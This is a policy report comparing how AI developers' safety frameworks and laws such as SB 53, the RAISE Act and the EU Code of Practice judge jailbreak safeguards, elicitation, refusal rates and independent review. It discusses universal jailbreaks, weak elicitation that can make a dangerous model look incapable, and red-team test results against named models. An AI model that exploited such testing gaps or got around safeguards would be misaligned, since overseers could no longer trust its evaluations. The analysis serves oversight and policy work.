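Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer. A review of deadlines alone would have missed the second problem, which was more important because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look incapable. Anthropic judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models to be low.

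### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI's April 2025 framework is firmer about consequences but vaguer about the standard safeguards must meet. OpenAI wrote that it would not deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". The Decoder reported that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but management decides. Safeguards must be in place before deployment at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level, before any customer can reach the model.

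The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" and said it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. Because "sufficiently" has no fixed meaning, two reviewers could accept the same finding, such as the 91.5 percent refusal rate in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, and disagree about whether it permits release. OpenAI could reply that reviewers can use its list of possible claims about malicious users, such as robustness and usage monitoring, to decide what to look for, but the list doesn't settle what counts as sufficient.

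OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that two weeks earlier, after the Hugging Face breach, the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its protections. The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes delay training when a safeguard fails, though the failure was in containment during research, not in limits on what customers could elicit.

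Another criticism, reported by Fortune (2025), concerns a provision that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its requirements, but a single careless release by a competitor could still lead it to lower them.

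Meta's February 2025 framework bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that gives dangerous help may therefore stay below the threshold if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. This standard is close to the claim of no added help and shares its weakness, a baseline that changes over time.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework comes closest to the safety cases described earlier. When a model reaches a listed capability level, the company prepares a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before general release. The company therefore has to connect its test results to a conclusion about risk, but the people who write the safety case and those who assess it all work for Google. Amazon's and Microsoft's February 2025 frameworks likewise allowed the release of highly capable models only if the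 company itself considered its safeguards adequate.

xAI set a number. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries before the company would deploy it. Outsiders can understand such a limit at once, and a company that misses it cannot easily explain the failure away.

A model that answers four of 100 restricted queries passes the 5 percent limit. But with so few queries, its true rate could be as high as about 9 percent, using the same 95 percent standard as the rule of three. To be confident that the rate is below 5 percent, the company could allow no more than one answer in 100. Even then, the result would apply only to queries like those in the test. The limit also counts every answer equally, although an answer that supplies one missing step of a weapons project may matter more than answers to ten general questions.

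Attackers do not word their requests like the average test query. A model could answer 4 percent of plain requests, satisfy the limit, and still be as easy to break as Grok 4.5 was in FAR.AI's test. The choice of queries matters just as much. In SecureBio's tests in November 2026, Grok 4.7 failed to refuse about 20 percent of the risky prompts, four times the 2025 limit. This does not prove a violation, because SecureBio's prompts also cover topics meant for verified researchers.

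### What the laws add

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. It does not set a standard for how well safeguards must work. Under the law, catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's policy uses the term more loosely, and the company meets the law's requirements through separate documents.

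The part of the law most relevant to the claim prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can sue large developers for fines of up to $1 million per violation.

A developer would find it hard to defend a claim that nobody can get help with biological weapons from its model if its own files described a jailbreak it had not yet fixed. A true statement that its testers found no universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours would probably be legally safe, even if someone found one the next day. The law thus gives companies a reason to report what they tested and avoid the word "cannot", but also a reason to say as little as possible. It cannot correct a weak standard, because a company can comply by keeping a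 weak promise.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The deadline helps if a working jailbreak counts as an incident, because regulators could then learn of it while attackers are still using it. If developers have to report only after serious harm, the report will come too late to support a claim about elicitation.

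The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. It has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, with a safety margin, and to use safeguards that withstand jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Their testers should elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as realistic attackers could. Signatories also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

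The code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding, so a developer that does not sign must show compliance another way. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore reject a developer's judgment that its risk is acceptable, which none of the company frameworks allows an outsider to do. But the developer proposes the criteria, and the code sets no minimum time for a jailbreak or maximum number of successful attackers.

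The US government has mostly relied on agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the body that later became CAISI access to major new models before and after release. Its testers can draw on knowledge about state attackers that companies don't have, but the agreements gave it no power to block a release. When the government wanted Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, it had to use export controls.

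In September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord describes four layers of oversight, and the White House was considering making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves". Audits could make a developer's evidence more trustworthy, but an auditor needs a standard, and if that standard is the company's own framework, it is still vague.

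| Document | Attackers covered | What the developer must show | Evidence | Who judges | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Individuals and small teams at first, states at the highest level | A strong argument that jailbreaks are hard to use reliably and for long | Tests, red-teaming, bounties and Risk Reports | Chief executive and policy officer, sometimes the board and trust | Disclosure, with a duty to delay only in listed situations |
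| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | From novices to experts, depending on the level | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize severe harm | Capability tests and tests of the safeguards | Management, on the advice of an internal group | No deployment |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Depends on the capability level | A safety case that the risk is acceptable | Evaluations and tests of safeguards | A corporate governance body | No general release |
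| EU code, July 2025 | Realistic attackers | Acceptable risk, with a margin | Internal tests and usually outside ones | The developer, then the Commission | Restriction or withdrawal, and possible fines |
| SB 53, January 2026 | Any, if the harm could be catastrophic | That it follows its published framework and makes no misleading statements | The developer's own framework and summaries | The attorney general and the courts | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

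### Who should judge, and how strictly

The most common complaint about the company frameworks is that developers judge themselves. In 2025, Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it, collected most of the evidence and concluded that it had passed. It may have been right, but readers had to trust a company that would earn money from a favorable answer. Anthropic largely accepts this criticism, and its policy says that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.

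Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed putting some of this into law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) names five principles for legislation: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who get access similar to an employee's. An embedded evaluator could compare a public claim about safeguards with the company's internal records, which an occasional outside tester usually cannot do. But a company can withdraw access from evaluators it invites, so a legal right to access would make their findings more credible.

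When developers judge their own safety claims, redaction makes it harder for outsiders to correct their mistakes. Developers say that a full account of their threat models and weaknesses would help attackers, and for some details they are clearly right. The public does not need those details if an independent reviewer has seen them and can say whether they change the conclusion. Anthropic's rules for outside review would provide such a reviewer, but they do not require a review of weapons claims about today's models unless the trust asks for one. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and sensitive security information if they describe and justify the redactions.

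Developers defend qualitative standards by pointing out that nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe well. The example safety case showed how large that uncertainty can be. But a standard can still include numbers that developers can measure, such as how long testers need to find a jailbreak, how long a published one keeps working and how many accounts use it. Anthropic could turn its forecast of one day in five to ten into a limit by committing in advance to restrict access after, for instance, ten consecutive days with an unrepaired universal jailbreak. Outsiders could then tell whether the company had kept its commitment, though this would not show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

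The opposite worry is that governments will demand too much. If a single jailbreak were enough to keep a model off the market, probably no leading developer could sell one, because expert testers have jailbroken so many leading models. Such a rule would also penalize companies that test thoroughly, since they would find more jailbreaks. None of the documents in the table sets this rule, but the Fable 5 suspension gave developers a reason to fear it in practice.

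As a middle option, regulators could require that no universal jailbreak turn up in a fixed test of common methods, such as FAR.AI's. This would remove the easiest attacks without requiring perfect defenses. Regulators would have to update the test often, because developers would train their models against it. Passing could only be a minimum requirement, since experts have broken a model that passed. To address more capable attackers, regulators would still need red teams with inside access and a deadline for fixing vulnerabilities.

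A common rule would also weaken the argument from competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each tie their standards partly to what rivals do. That makes some sense for one company, but when several do it, the least careful developer can influence everyone's standard. A legal minimum that applied to all of them would prevent this within one country, but foreign developers and models whose weights are already public could still influence standards there.

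Companies can choose to do more than their frameworks require. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and he presents Anthropic's steps as voluntary. The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but one day of trading is little evidence of what a long pause would cost. A customer also cannot count on a company to make the same choice when a competitor is about to overtake it.
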